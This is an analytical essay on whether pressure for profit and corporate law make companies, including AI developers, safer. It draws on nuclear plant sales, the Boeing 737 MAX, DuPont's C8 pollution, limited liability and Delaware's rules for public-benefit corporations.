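When American states deregulated their electricity markets, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. This increased the pressure for profit, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

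*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes at the reactors that utilities sold with changes at those they kept. After the sales, the sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes that signal a malfunction, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The reactors also produced more electricity. NBER's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry* found that operating efficiency rose by 10 percentage points, mainly because the plants spent fewer days shut down.

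Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. That effect was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a published *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, but neither found the increase in danger that critics of the sales had predicted.

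The other surprising finding is that toxic emissions fell at companies targeted by activist hedge funds, the investors whom critics most often accuse of short-termism. Akey and Appel (2020), in *Environmental Externalities of Activism*, matched 218 activist campaigns between 1994 and 2015 to the EPA's records of toxic chemicals at 1,333 plants. Emissions of each chemical fell by about 17% at the targeted companies' plants, compared with plants owned by companies that activists had not targeted. Emissions of chemicals that cause cancer and other chronic diseases fell by 24%.

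The companies cut production by about 10% and hadn't installed more pollution controls. Emissions per unit of output fell by only about 8%, and that result was not statistically significant in every test. Activists don't choose their targets at random, and a company with a struggling factory might have cut production without them. Some of the pollution may also have moved elsewhere, since a plant that is sold can keep polluting under its new owner. Institutional Investor's *Are Hedge Funds Good at Being Green* describes research by Yongqiang Chu and Daxuan Zhao, who found a larger fall for whole companies than for individual plants and suggest that targeted companies may have closed or sold their dirtiest plants.

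*The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (2026) reports that companies targeted by environmental activist investors spent more on pollution controls, and that their emissions fell while their financial performance suffered. The hedge funds' campaigns, by contrast, reduced pollution unintentionally, and a campaign that pushed a factory in good financial shape to produce more could have increased it.

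### When pressure for profit helps

The nuclear result makes sense because an owner loses a lot of money when an unsafe reactor has to shut down. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells power at $40 a megawatt-hour brings in nearly $1 million a day. Fuel is cheap, so a shutdown saves little and almost all of that revenue is lost profit. Customers bore much of the cost of poor operation under the old pricing rules, but shareholders bore it after the plants were sold, so even an owner interested only in this year's earnings had good reason to maintain the pumps.

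Hausman stresses that her explanation relies on a strong regulator with the power to close unsafe reactors, and warns that the result might not hold under weaker rules. The result might also fail at a plant that is about to close for good, because the owner would have few future profits to protect. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors whose operating licences had taken longer to review went on to have fewer reportable safety events. This fits the view that close regulation matters more than who owns the plant, though it doesn't prove that slow reviews made the reactors safer.

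The other results mostly follow the same pattern. An injured worker often costs the employer money only later and indirectly, and Caskey and Ozel found less damage where unions, insurance costs or government customers made that cost harder to ignore. Bad loans may take years to fail, and listed banks made more of them. Carbon dioxide costs the emitter hardly anything, and private equity ownership did not reduce emissions. So pressure for early profit seems to improve safety when a lapse quickly costs the company money, and to harm it when the company pays much later. If the company never pays, how far ahead its owners look should matter little. This explanation was fitted to the results afterwards, and nobody has tested it across industries with a common measure of harm.

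Regulators can make companies pay for a lapse sooner only if they can detect it. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, point out that many profitable practices are hard to observe and regulate, such as drug companies' aggressive marketing of opioids. The harm to society from the addiction and overdoses that can follow is far greater than anything the companies could owe in court.

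### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Many commentators say Boeing caused them by putting its share price before its engineering. Investigators have documented the decisions involved unusually well, so it is possible to examine which ones short-termism explains.

The first was to update an old aircraft instead of designing a new one. In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, agreed in July 2011 to buy 260 Airbus jets, along with 200 from Boeing. Some of the Boeing jets were to be 737s with new engines, a model that Boeing's board did not approve until the next month. A new design would have cost far more and taken years longer, and in that time Airbus would have signed up customers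 who might stay for decades.

The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward on the 737's low wing, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, engineers added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without pilot action. At first it acted only on signals from two different kinds of sensor. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended it to lower speeds, removed the need for one of those signals and let it move the tail's stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. MCAS now relied on a single sensor measuring the angle of the wing to the airflow, although the aircraft had two of them. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

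Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (US House transportation committee, 2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

Money influenced what airlines learned about MCAS. Boeing sold the MAX on the promise that pilots of older 737s would need no simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. The House committee found that Boeing employees discussed in 2013 how describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. Boeing later got permission from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out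 of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

The FAA might have caught the problem, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, whose pay and careers Boeing controlled. In a 2016 internal survey obtained by the House committee, 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about problems with MCAS or the training plans and did not tell the agency. There is a practical case for delegating this work, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than any government office could. But it weakened the kind of outside check that Hausman's nuclear result depends on.

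Critics who blame shareholders point to the roughly $43 billion that Boeing spent on share buybacks between 2013 and early 2019. That sum shows what the company's leaders valued and that Boeing could afford a safer MCAS. The later fix was mostly a software change, which compared readings from both sensors and stopped the system from activating repeatedly, along with simulator training for pilots.

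The early saving was tiny compared with the eventual loss. Southwest's first firm order was for 150 of the aircraft, so its discount put $150 million at stake, while the crisis cost Boeing more than $20 billion. On those figures alone, avoiding the training was a good bet only if the chance of such a disaster was below 0.75%. The true threshold was higher because other customers also valued the saving on training. Even so, a patient owner who understood the danger would surely have paid for the second sensor, so the decision not to looks short-termist by Roe's test. It could also have been an ordinary mistake, because managers who believed that pilots would cope in four seconds saw no large future loss to weigh against the saving. Financial targets may have contributed earlier, by giving people a reason not to question that belief.

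Ignorance is a weaker excuse for keeping the aircraft flying after the first crash. Within weeks, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Airlines kept flying the aircraft while Boeing worked on new software. Seven weeks after the crash, Boeing's board raised the dividend by 20% and authorised another $20 billion of share buybacks. Grounding the fleet would have cost Boeing money immediately, but waiting led to a far larger loss. However, the FAA also chose to wait, even though it has no shareholders.

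Short-termism therefore explains a substantial part of the failure, chiefly the effort to avoid training and perhaps the delay after the first crash. It is a poor explanation for the original decision to put new engines on the 737, which was a reasonable response to a rival that threatened Boeing's sales for decades. Airbus had also put new engines on its own aircraft, without the same result, and it too was a listed company, although European governments held about a quarter of its shares. Relying on a single sensor was an engineering error, and delegated certification helped it go uncorrected. We can't tell from one company's history how often a patient owner would have made the same mistakes. Boeing's shareholders, who lost a great deal, later sued its directors for failing to oversee safety.

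### When the worst accident has never happened

All these studies measure events that happen often enough to count. The most important nuclear risk is a catastrophe, which Hausman acknowledges her data can't measure directly. She has to assume that reactors with fewer small malfunctions are also less likely to have a disaster. There is some basis for this assumption. *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, notes that minor incidents often reveal the conditions behind serious accidents. The day before the Indonesian crash, for example, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight, but its crew landed safely.

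But a company can get better at preventing small accidents while a large one becomes more likely. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005. Cohn and colleagues cite investigators who found that managers, under intense pressure to cut costs, had twice dropped the replacement of a pressure valve from draft budgets. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refineries were under control. Falls and cuts have different causes from explosions, so a manager can reduce minor injuries while underfunding the maintenance that prevents explosions.

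With a new technology, nobody knows which small failures matter. Pressure for profit may help reduce failures that drive customers away, such as a model deceiving its users, much as it encourages a reactor's owner to prevent outages. It is unclear whether reducing these failures also makes a model less likely to help somebody cause mass casualties. If it doesn't, a company could improve on every measure its customers and investors watch while the danger to everyone else grows.

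A clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, and assume for simplicity that each release carried the same independent risk p. The chance of getting through all 20 safely is (1 − p)²⁰, which is still 5% when p is about 14%. The record alone therefore can't rule out a risk that high with the usual 95% confidence. Engineers may have better reasons to think the risk is far lower, but those reasons come from tests and arguments that investors find hard to judge. Anyone who wants to launch on time can cite the 20 safe releases instead.

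Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX only after a second crash, even though they were experienced, had a century of aviation accidents to learn from, and were overseeing a company whose business depended on safe flight. The nuclear plants' owners had a reason to be careful every day because an inspector could recognize a dangerous reactor and shut it down. For a technology without that history, regulators must decide what to inspect and when to order a halt without past accidents to learn from.

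## Would patient shareholders be enough?

Patient shareholders may not be enough if a company's technology could do harm many times larger than everything the company owns, because they would bear only a fraction of the loss. Many investors and executives believe that a company with a long enough horizon will look after safety by itself, since a disaster would ruin the company along with its victims. Boeing's history seems to support them, because its shareholders would have been richer if it had made MCAS safer from the start. But Boeing survived and could pay for most of what followed, which might not be true of a company with a more powerful technology.

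### A release decision in numbers

Suppose an AI company worth $500 billion can release a model early, but doing so creates a 1% chance of a disaster in ten years that causes $5 trillion of harm. If the disaster happens, the company pays out all it has and its shares become worthless. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

The owners' expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. An owner who discounts the future at 8% a year values that loss at about $2.3 billion today, while a more patient owner who discounts it at 2% values it at $4.1 billion. If the early release brings in $3 billion, only the impatient owner will want it, but if it brings in $10 billion, both will. Society's expected loss is 1% of $5 trillion, which is $50 billion before discounting and still $41 billion at the patient owner's rate.

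In general, the owners come out ahead when

G > p × min(V, H) / (1 + r)ᵀ

where G is the gain from releasing early, p the chance of disaster, V the value of the company, H the harm, r the discount rate and T the number of years until the harm. Patience lowers r, but even at a rate of zero the owners' expected loss cannot exceed p × V, or $5 billion here. An owner with unlimited patience would therefore accept the risk for $6 billion.

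Other invented numbers give different answers. In this table each row changes one assumption, and all losses are in today's money.

| Assumption changed | Owners' expected loss at 8% | Owners' expected loss at 2% | Society's expected loss at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.3bn | $4.1bn | $41bn |
| Harm of $400 billion | $1.9bn | $3.3bn | $3.3bn |
| Harm of $50 trillion | $2.3bn | $4.1bn | $410bn |
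| Company worth $2 trillion | $9.3bn | $16.4bn | $41bn |
| Harm comes after 30 years | $0.5bn | $2.8bn | $28bn |
| Chance of disaster 0.1% | $0.2bn | $0.4bn | $4.1bn |

If the harm is $400 billion, the company can pay for all of it, so a patient owner would turn down the $3 billion gain, as society would want. Raising the harm from $5 trillion to $50 trillion makes no difference to the owners, who would lose everything in either case. If the chance of a $5 trillion disaster is only 0.1%, a $10 billion gain exceeds society's expected loss, so releasing early could be the right decision.

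The example probably understates the effect of patience, because a patient owner would also value the company more highly. If the $500 billion represents profits of $40 billion a year forever at a discount rate of 8%, the same profits are worth $2 trillion at 2%. The owner would then expect to lose $16.4 billion and would refuse the $10 billion gain. A gain of $20 billion would still be tempting, though society would expect to lose twice as much.

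### Damage that a company cannot pay for

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed how this changes people's behaviour before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that does $100,000 of harm to others the same as one that does $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. Such people may take up activities that are not worth the risk once the harm to others is counted. Shavell's example is an electric company with assets of $100 million building a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

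Patient shareholders may also take too little care once they have started. If x is the cost of care, p(x) the resulting chance of an accident and H the harm, society does best when x + p(x)H is as small as possible. An owner who is liable for every accident but has only V to pay with will minimise x + p(x)V, and will take no care if V is small enough.

Suppose the imaginary AI company could halve the 1% risk with a $3 billion testing programme. Ignoring discounting, this would reduce society's expected loss by $25 billion but the owners' by only $2.5 billion, so the owners would refuse to pay for it.

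The owners might agree to fund the testing programme under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. If the courts regarded the programme as proper care, completing it would free the owners from the whole $5 billion of expected liability, so it would be worth the $3 billion. For this reason, Shavell concludes that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule. But a court has to know what proper care was, which is hard when a technology is new and its developers disagree about how to test it. The owners would also not be liable for the 0.5% risk that remained after testing, so they could still launch a model that was too dangerous to release at all.

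Such a company also won't choose to insure itself fully. A person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would be spending 70% of the premium on losses that other people would otherwise bear. Most of the remedies Shavell considers, such as compulsory insurance and safety regulation, have to come from outside the company.

Polluters have left large cleanup bills unpaid. Under the American Superfund law of 1980, the government can make companies pay to clean up toxic sites, even long after a site has closed. The government claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical, $3.6 billion from Asarco and $2.1 billion from Chemtura. All three filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of the money.

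Companies often run risky plants through subsidiaries, which gives the parent company its own limited liability. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) used a Supreme Court case to test whether this protection leads plants to pollute more. When a subsidiary could not pay for a cleanup, courts in some regions had held liable any parent that controlled it or merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere required proof of fraud or similar abuse of the subsidiary's separate status. The Supreme Court rejected the broader rules in United States v. Bestfoods (1998). After that, a parent was normally liable only if it had run the polluting plant itself.

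Akey and Appel compared plants in regions where parent companies had gained protection with plants elsewhere, allowing for differences between parent companies and between chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the plants whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. These plants did not produce more or employ more people, but they made 15% to 17% fewer changes to equipment and production that prevent pollution. Pollution did not rise at plants without a parent company, so a local boom or a regional change in attitudes is unlikely to explain the increase.

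Most of the increase came from subsidiaries in poor financial health. That fits Shavell's argument, because limited liability protects a parent only when the subsidiary cannot pay. The exact percentages are less certain, because nearly 85% of the records showed no ground pollution and there were only eleven regions, each a court circuit. The result did hold when any one circuit was removed.

Short-termism may have contributed. The effect was strong among parent companies that were themselves close to financial distress and so may have needed cash immediately. It was also nearly three times as large at plants with listed parents. But a patient parent company would have welcomed the ruling too. Around the time of the oral arguments, share prices rose by about 1% more at the companies with the most to gain, though prices did not react when the court announced its decision.

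A later ruling, in the 2008 Apex Oil case, had the opposite effect. It limited companies' ability to shed certain environmental liabilities in bankruptcy, which left less money for their creditors. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that pollution then fell at companies near bankruptcy that released chemicals subject to those liabilities. The creditors now stood to lose money from the pollution, though they had become no more patient or public-spirited.

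### DuPont and C8

DuPont could have paid for the harm it did with C8, the Teflon chemical in Roe's example, also called PFOA. By 1984 it knew that C8 was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. That year it also learned that the chemical had reached drinking water near its West Virginia plant. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, reconstructed DuPont's response using internal documents from later lawsuits. At a meeting in May 1984, executives considered giving up C8, installing an incinerator to reduce pollution, or carrying on as before. They chose to carry on, and the company later more than doubled its production.

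The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, a total of $18.8 million in 1984 terms. Shapira and Zingales estimate that not building it cost society at least $369 million, far more than the incinerator would have. Their estimate covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people who lived nearby and leaves out all damage to the environment.

The case for the incinerator was much less clear for DuPont's shareholders. The company's fines, settlements and related health costs up to 2017 exceeded $1.1 billion, but nearly all of that fell due between 21 and 33 years after the meeting. Shapira and Zingales discounted these sums at 9.8%, the interest rate on safe government debt in 1984, which made them worth only about $100 million at the time of the decision. At that value, the incinerator would have paid for itself only if the chance of being caught was above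 19% (18.8/100).

Discounting at the interest rate on government debt is hardly a sign of impatience. But suppose DuPont's owner had not discounted the future at all. If the incinerator's running costs had risen by 4.2% a year, the inflation rate Americans expected in 1984, the total cost would have been about $58 million by 2013, when DuPont stopped using C8. Dividing that by $1.1 billion gives a break-even chance of about 5%. Even unlimited patience would therefore have changed the decision only if the chance of being caught was between 5% and 19%. Making DuPont pay ten years sooner would have had nearly as much effect, since Shapira and Zingales calculate that this alone would have lowered the break-even chance to 7.4%.

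They argue that the real chance of DuPont being held responsible was below 19%, because it took several strokes of luck. The lawyer who sued had spent his career defending chemical companies and knew what to look for. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realising that a court could obtain them. West Virginia had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill, and the lawyers spent part of a settlement on an enormous health study instead of sharing it out. If four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen only 6.25% of the time.

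This calculation is weaker than it looks, because almost any real chain of events seems improbable afterwards, and another lawyer or scientist might have exposed DuPont by a different route. There is better evidence that a manager in 1984 could reasonably have expected information about dangerous chemicals to stay hidden. Companies rarely reported it before 1991, when the EPA offered a partial amnesty and received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years combined.

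It is also unclear whether anyone at DuPont made this calculation. According to the record of the 1984 meeting, there was a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, and Shapira and Zingales found no clear proof that senior executives knowingly chose to harm people. But when DuPont's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study the effects of exposure, executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". An AI developer could have the same reason to avoid a test whose results might later appear in court.

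The executives had little reason to fear for their careers. By 2003, when the national press began to take an interest, 19 of DuPont's 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired. The press coverage did not link the other ten to the pollution.

Shapira and Zingales chose DuPont partly because its reputation made it seem an unlikely culprit. A single case is not enough to establish how often pollution is profitable. But this one is hard to reconcile with the belief that pursuing long-term value always means pursuing safety, because the delay that made the harm hard to trace also reduced its cost to the company.

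Shareholders might still have objected if they had known, because many people don't want to make money by poisoning their neighbours. Shapira and Zingales doubt that a vote would have protected the residents. DuPont had one very large shareholder with a lot of money at stake, and the executives who were hiding the facts from the public would have decided what to tell shareholders before the vote.

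### Investors who own the whole market

Selfish shareholders can still have a reason to restrain a company if they also own other businesses that it harms. Index funds often do, because they buy a small part of every company in a market. A bank that takes reckless risks may earn more for its own shareholders, but if it sets off a financial crisis, the fund loses money on its other holdings.

Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, uses this fact as the basis for a theory of how large investors should behave. Modern portfolio theory, the standard theory of investing, distinguishes risks that affect one company from systematic risks that affect the whole market. Holding shares in many companies reduces only the risks specific to each company. Since fund managers already diversify in this way, Gordon argues that they can help their clients most by reducing systematic risk. His main examples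 are climate change, financial instability and social instability, and he wants managers to support shareholder proposals that would reduce them.

A global AI disaster would be another systematic risk. Suppose the imaginary AI company belongs entirely to people who own the whole stock market, and that $1 trillion of the harm it cannot pay for falls on other listed companies. The owners' expected loss rises from $5 billion to $15 billion, which is worth $12.3 billion today at a 2% discount rate. A patient owner would now refuse the $10 billion gain but still accept a $20 billion one. An impatient owner, who values that loss at $6.9 billion today, would accept either gain.

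Diversified ownership helps most with disasters that damage the whole economy. It would have done little for DuPont's neighbours, whose illnesses hardly affected the profits of other listed companies. Even in a global disaster, much of the loss would fall on people who own few shares or none, and a fund's accounts would not include it.

Tallarita (2023) argues in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* that index funds bear too little of the social cost of climate change to press hard for change. He adds that most carbon-emitting companies are private or controlled by a dominant shareholder, so index funds have little power over them. An AI developer that stays private, or whose founders keep most of the votes, would be equally hard to influence.

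Fund managers also have clients whose interests conflict. The same firm may run one fund that holds the whole market and another that holds only energy companies. If an energy company made a costly cut in emissions, it could help investors in the first fund at the expense of those in the second. In *Fiduciary Deadlock*, Tallarita considers ExxonMobil cutting its emissions for the benefit of other companies. ExxonMobil's managers owe duties to its shareholders, some of whom own little else and would pay for the cut without sharing in the other companies' gains.

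In a reply to critics, Gordon (2023) points out that the law already lets directors favour one kind of shareholder. In Sinclair Oil v. Levien, a parent company had made its subsidiary pay out so much in dividends that the subsidiary could not afford to explore for oil, while the parent used its share of the money to explore. The court allowed the dividends because the other shareholders had received their share too. Gordon asks why directors who may accommodate a controlling owner may not also accommodate diversified investors. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike the subsidiary's other shareholders, who got their dividends, somebody who owns only ExxonMobil would get nothing from higher profits at other companies.

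Investors may have more influence over politics than over company decisions. *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2025) argues that investors who own the whole market are badly equipped to direct companies towards efficient climate solutions, but could help environmental laws pass by making sure that companies' lobbying matches their public promises. The same approach might suit AI, because an index fund has no good way to judge whether a model is ready for release but can easily see when a developer is lobbying against a safety law it claims to support.

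In McRitchie v. Zuckerberg (2024), a shareholder in Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to turn what investors may ask of directors into a legal duty. He sued in Delaware, whose law governs most large American companies, and argued that where most shareholders are diversified, the directors' fiduciary duty to them covers the company's effects on their other investments.

The court refused to impose a duty on directors to protect the whole market. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), it also described how a company could accept such a duty voluntarily, and warned against expecting too much social reform from the corporate law of one small state. Founders can therefore choose to give their directors this duty, but diversified investors cannot get a court to impose it on a company that has not accepted it.

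## What does company law let directors do, and what does public-benefit status add?

Delaware law obliges directors to put profit first in only a few situations, and deciding how much to spend on safety is rarely one of them. Executives often say that the obligation is general. But the directors of an ordinary company can postpone or cancel a product, and a shareholder who sues them over the lost sales will almost certainly lose. The law is much stricter when somebody is trying to buy the company, and becoming a public-benefit corporation (PBC) makes the clearest difference in that situation.

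### What an ordinary board may do

Delaware courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. The court presumes that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the outcome. Unless the shareholder who sued can disprove one of these, the directors win as long as their decision had some rational business purpose, even if it was unwise.

Suppose a board delays an AI model's release by a month to finish testing it and loses $300 million in sales. If a shareholder sues, the directors can answer that an unsafe model might have led to lawsuits or driven customers away. They won't have to prove that the tests were worth $300 million. The business judgment rule would probably protect even the imaginary company that spent $3 billion on testing to spare its owners an expected loss of $2.5 billion, because judges don't check a board's calculations.

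Directors need to connect the spending with shareholders' interests somehow. In eBay v. Newmark (2010), the Delaware Court of Chancery wrote that it would not question rational judgments about how charitable gifts, higher wages or a company's culture eventually benefit shareholders. But the directors in that case had hardly tried to make the connection.

The case concerned craigslist, a website where people could post most classified ads free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares. eBay bought 28.4% of the company in 2004 and later began to compete with it. In January 2008 Newmark and Buckmaster responded by staggering the election of directors, so that eBay could no longer choose one by itself. They also issued new shares on terms that eBay declined, which cut its holding to 24.9%. Even without staggered elections, eBay would have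 needed a quarter of the shares to be sure of one of the three board seats.

Finally, they adopted a poison pill. It lets existing shareholders buy new shares at a very low price if an unwelcome investor's stake passes a set limit, which makes a takeover prohibitively expensive. Newmark and Buckmaster said it would protect craigslist's public-service mission after their deaths, when eBay might buy shares from their heirs.

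The judge admired their wish to serve communities but found that they had made no serious attempt to show how refusing to earn more from the site helped shareholders. He held that they couldn't accept millions of dollars from eBay and then run the company for purely philanthropic ends. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. The court upheld the staggered elections but cancelled the poison pill and the new shares, according to *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson.

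The judge in this case didn't order craigslist to charge for more of its ads, and the two men stayed in control, though lawyers often cite the case as proof that Delaware directors must put shareholders first. The men lost partly because they had used a takeover defence, which courts examine more closely than everyday business decisions, and partly because they admitted that their policy wasn't about making money. The judge pointed to a more promising argument, that free ads attract the users whom New York estate agents will pay to reach.

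An AI company's board could nearly always find an argument of that kind for a safety measure. Its legal position would be weaker if its minutes showed that the directors had approved the measure purely for the public's sake, knowing it would cost shareholders more than it could ever save them. But that may be the real reason for a measure if the company would never have to pay for the harm it does.

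### When the company is for sale

In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon was trying to escape a hostile bid from Pantry Pride. Its directors agreed to sell to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, which had promised to support the value of notes held by Revlon's creditors. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled the following year that once the company was for sale, the directors had to get shareholders the best price and couldn't accept less to protect the creditors. So a board that has decided to sell an AI company for cash can't take a lower offer just because the bidder has a better safety record.

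An offer alone does not trigger this duty. In Paramount v. Time (1990), the Delaware courts let the publisher Time resist a bid from Paramount and continue with its plan to combine with Warner. They gave some weight to Time's wish to protect its journalistic culture, though the eBay opinion calls this "a muted embrace". Directors who have no plan to sell can therefore refuse even a very high price, at least until shareholders replace them.

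### The duty to keep watch

Directors can also breach their duties by paying too little attention. Since the Caremark case of 1996, they have had to make a good-faith effort to set up some system for learning about serious problems, and to respond to the warnings it produces.

Shareholders who sue directors for poor oversight usually fail. They must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their jobs or ignored red flags (Goodwin, 2019). Courts have called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

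The Delaware Supreme Court let one of these claims go ahead in Marchand v. Barnhill (2019). Blue Bell, one of the largest American ice cream makers, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and the company had to recall all its products, which brought it close to bankruptcy, according to the law firm Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). Willkie (2019), another law firm, notes that food safety was Blue Bell's most important legal risk, yet its board had no committee for it. The court concluded that, if the shareholders' account was true, the directors had made no good-faith effort to oversee food safety.

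Boeing's shareholders brought a similar claim over the 737 MAX. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed most of it to proceed. The D&O Diary (2021), a blog about directors' liability, reports that she found the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had set up no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and had ignored warnings between the first crash and the second. The parties settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the company agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety, keep at least three directors with relevant expertise and stop combining the jobs of chief executive and chair.

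Shapira (2022), in *Max Oversight Duties*, saw the ruling as a sign of a new era of heightened oversight duties. A second Boeing case suggests the change was smaller. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Shareholders sued again, and the same judge dismissed their case in August 2026.

Boeing's new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, according to Zurn (2026) in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. Managers told the directors about defective parts from a supplier, tools left inside aircraft and work done out of sequence, and described their plans to fix these problems. Zurn held that none of this alerted the board to continuing violations of the law or to a risk of serious damage to the company. She wrote that directors aren't liable "merely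 because a general risk materialized".

Directors must therefore watch for danger, but the law doesn't require them to succeed in preventing it. They also watch mainly on the company's behalf. Shareholders bring these suits in the company's name, and any money the directors or their insurers pay goes to the company rather than to the people who were hurt. An AI developer's board that hears regular safety reports has probably done enough to avoid liability, even if the managers' plans turn out to be inadequate. Warnings are also easier to recognise when a company breaks detailed rules, and AI companies are subject to far fewer such rules than aircraft makers.

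### Why votes and share prices matter more

None of these courts punished directors for spending too much on safety. The risk to a chief executive's own shareholding is a much stronger deterrent to such spending. If a chief executive owns $200 million of shares and a delayed release lowers the price by 5%, the executive is $10 million poorer by the end of the day. The business judgment rule protects a board's decision from judges, but investors can still sell without giving a reason and vote against the directors at the next election without showing that anyone broke the law.

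A takeover bid combines these pressures, because the bidder can offer shareholders a premium by promising to spend less on precautions. The directors can legally refuse, but they have to persuade shareholders to turn down the money.

Beliefs about the law could still affect what boards do. Directors who wrongly think they must maximise profit may reject a precaution that no court would have questioned, and a cautious lawyer may not correct them. The belief is also convenient because it lets a board blame the law for a choice it wanted to make anyway.

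### What the PBC statute requires

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The current statute, *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code, requires a PBC's charter to name at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost anything that helps people other than shareholders, including a reduction in harm, so preventing AI disasters would qualify. Directors must balance the named benefit with the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects.

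The statute doesn't assign weights to these interests. The board of the hypothetical AI company could approve the $3 billion testing programme because it spares society an expected loss of $25 billion, and could openly record that reason in its minutes. It could also decide from the same figures that shareholders had already given up enough, and reject the programme. Either decision would probably meet the statute's balancing requirement.

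Directors of a public-benefit corporation have strong protection if somebody disagrees with their decisions. They meet their duty to balance shareholder and public interests if their decision is informed and disinterested and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is close to the business judgment rule that protects other boards. Directors also owe no duty to the people the company affects or to the public that is supposed to benefit.

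Even a director who failed to balance these interests would be unlikely to owe damages. Delaware lets companies exempt their directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under the PBC statute, a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith for this purpose, unless the director has a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning shares in the company doesn't by itself create a conflict. A judge might still order the company to reverse a decision.

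At least every two years, the company must give its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must set out the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards and an assessment of the results. The board chooses the objectives and standards, so an AI developer could measure its contribution to humanity by the number of schools that use its products and leave out how often its models behave dangerously. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the statement or have outsiders check it, though the company's charter can.

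Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth $10 billion in a company valued at $500 billion. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, a holding worth $2 million is enough, or 0.0004% of the same company. Listing therefore makes it much easier to sue, though it also brings in more investors whose main interest is the share price. In either case, those suing must have an unusual motive, because they want the company to spend more on others and can expect little money if they win.

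Dropping public-benefit status used to be harder, because a company needed the votes of two-thirds of its shares. Under the original law, an existing company that wanted to become a PBC needed 90% of its shares, class by class, until the legislature lowered this to two-thirds in 2015. The Delaware General Assembly's act creating the form also gave some dissenting shareholders appraisal rights, which let them demand that the company buy their shares at a value set by a court. Justia's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still lists a section on special votes and appraisal rights.

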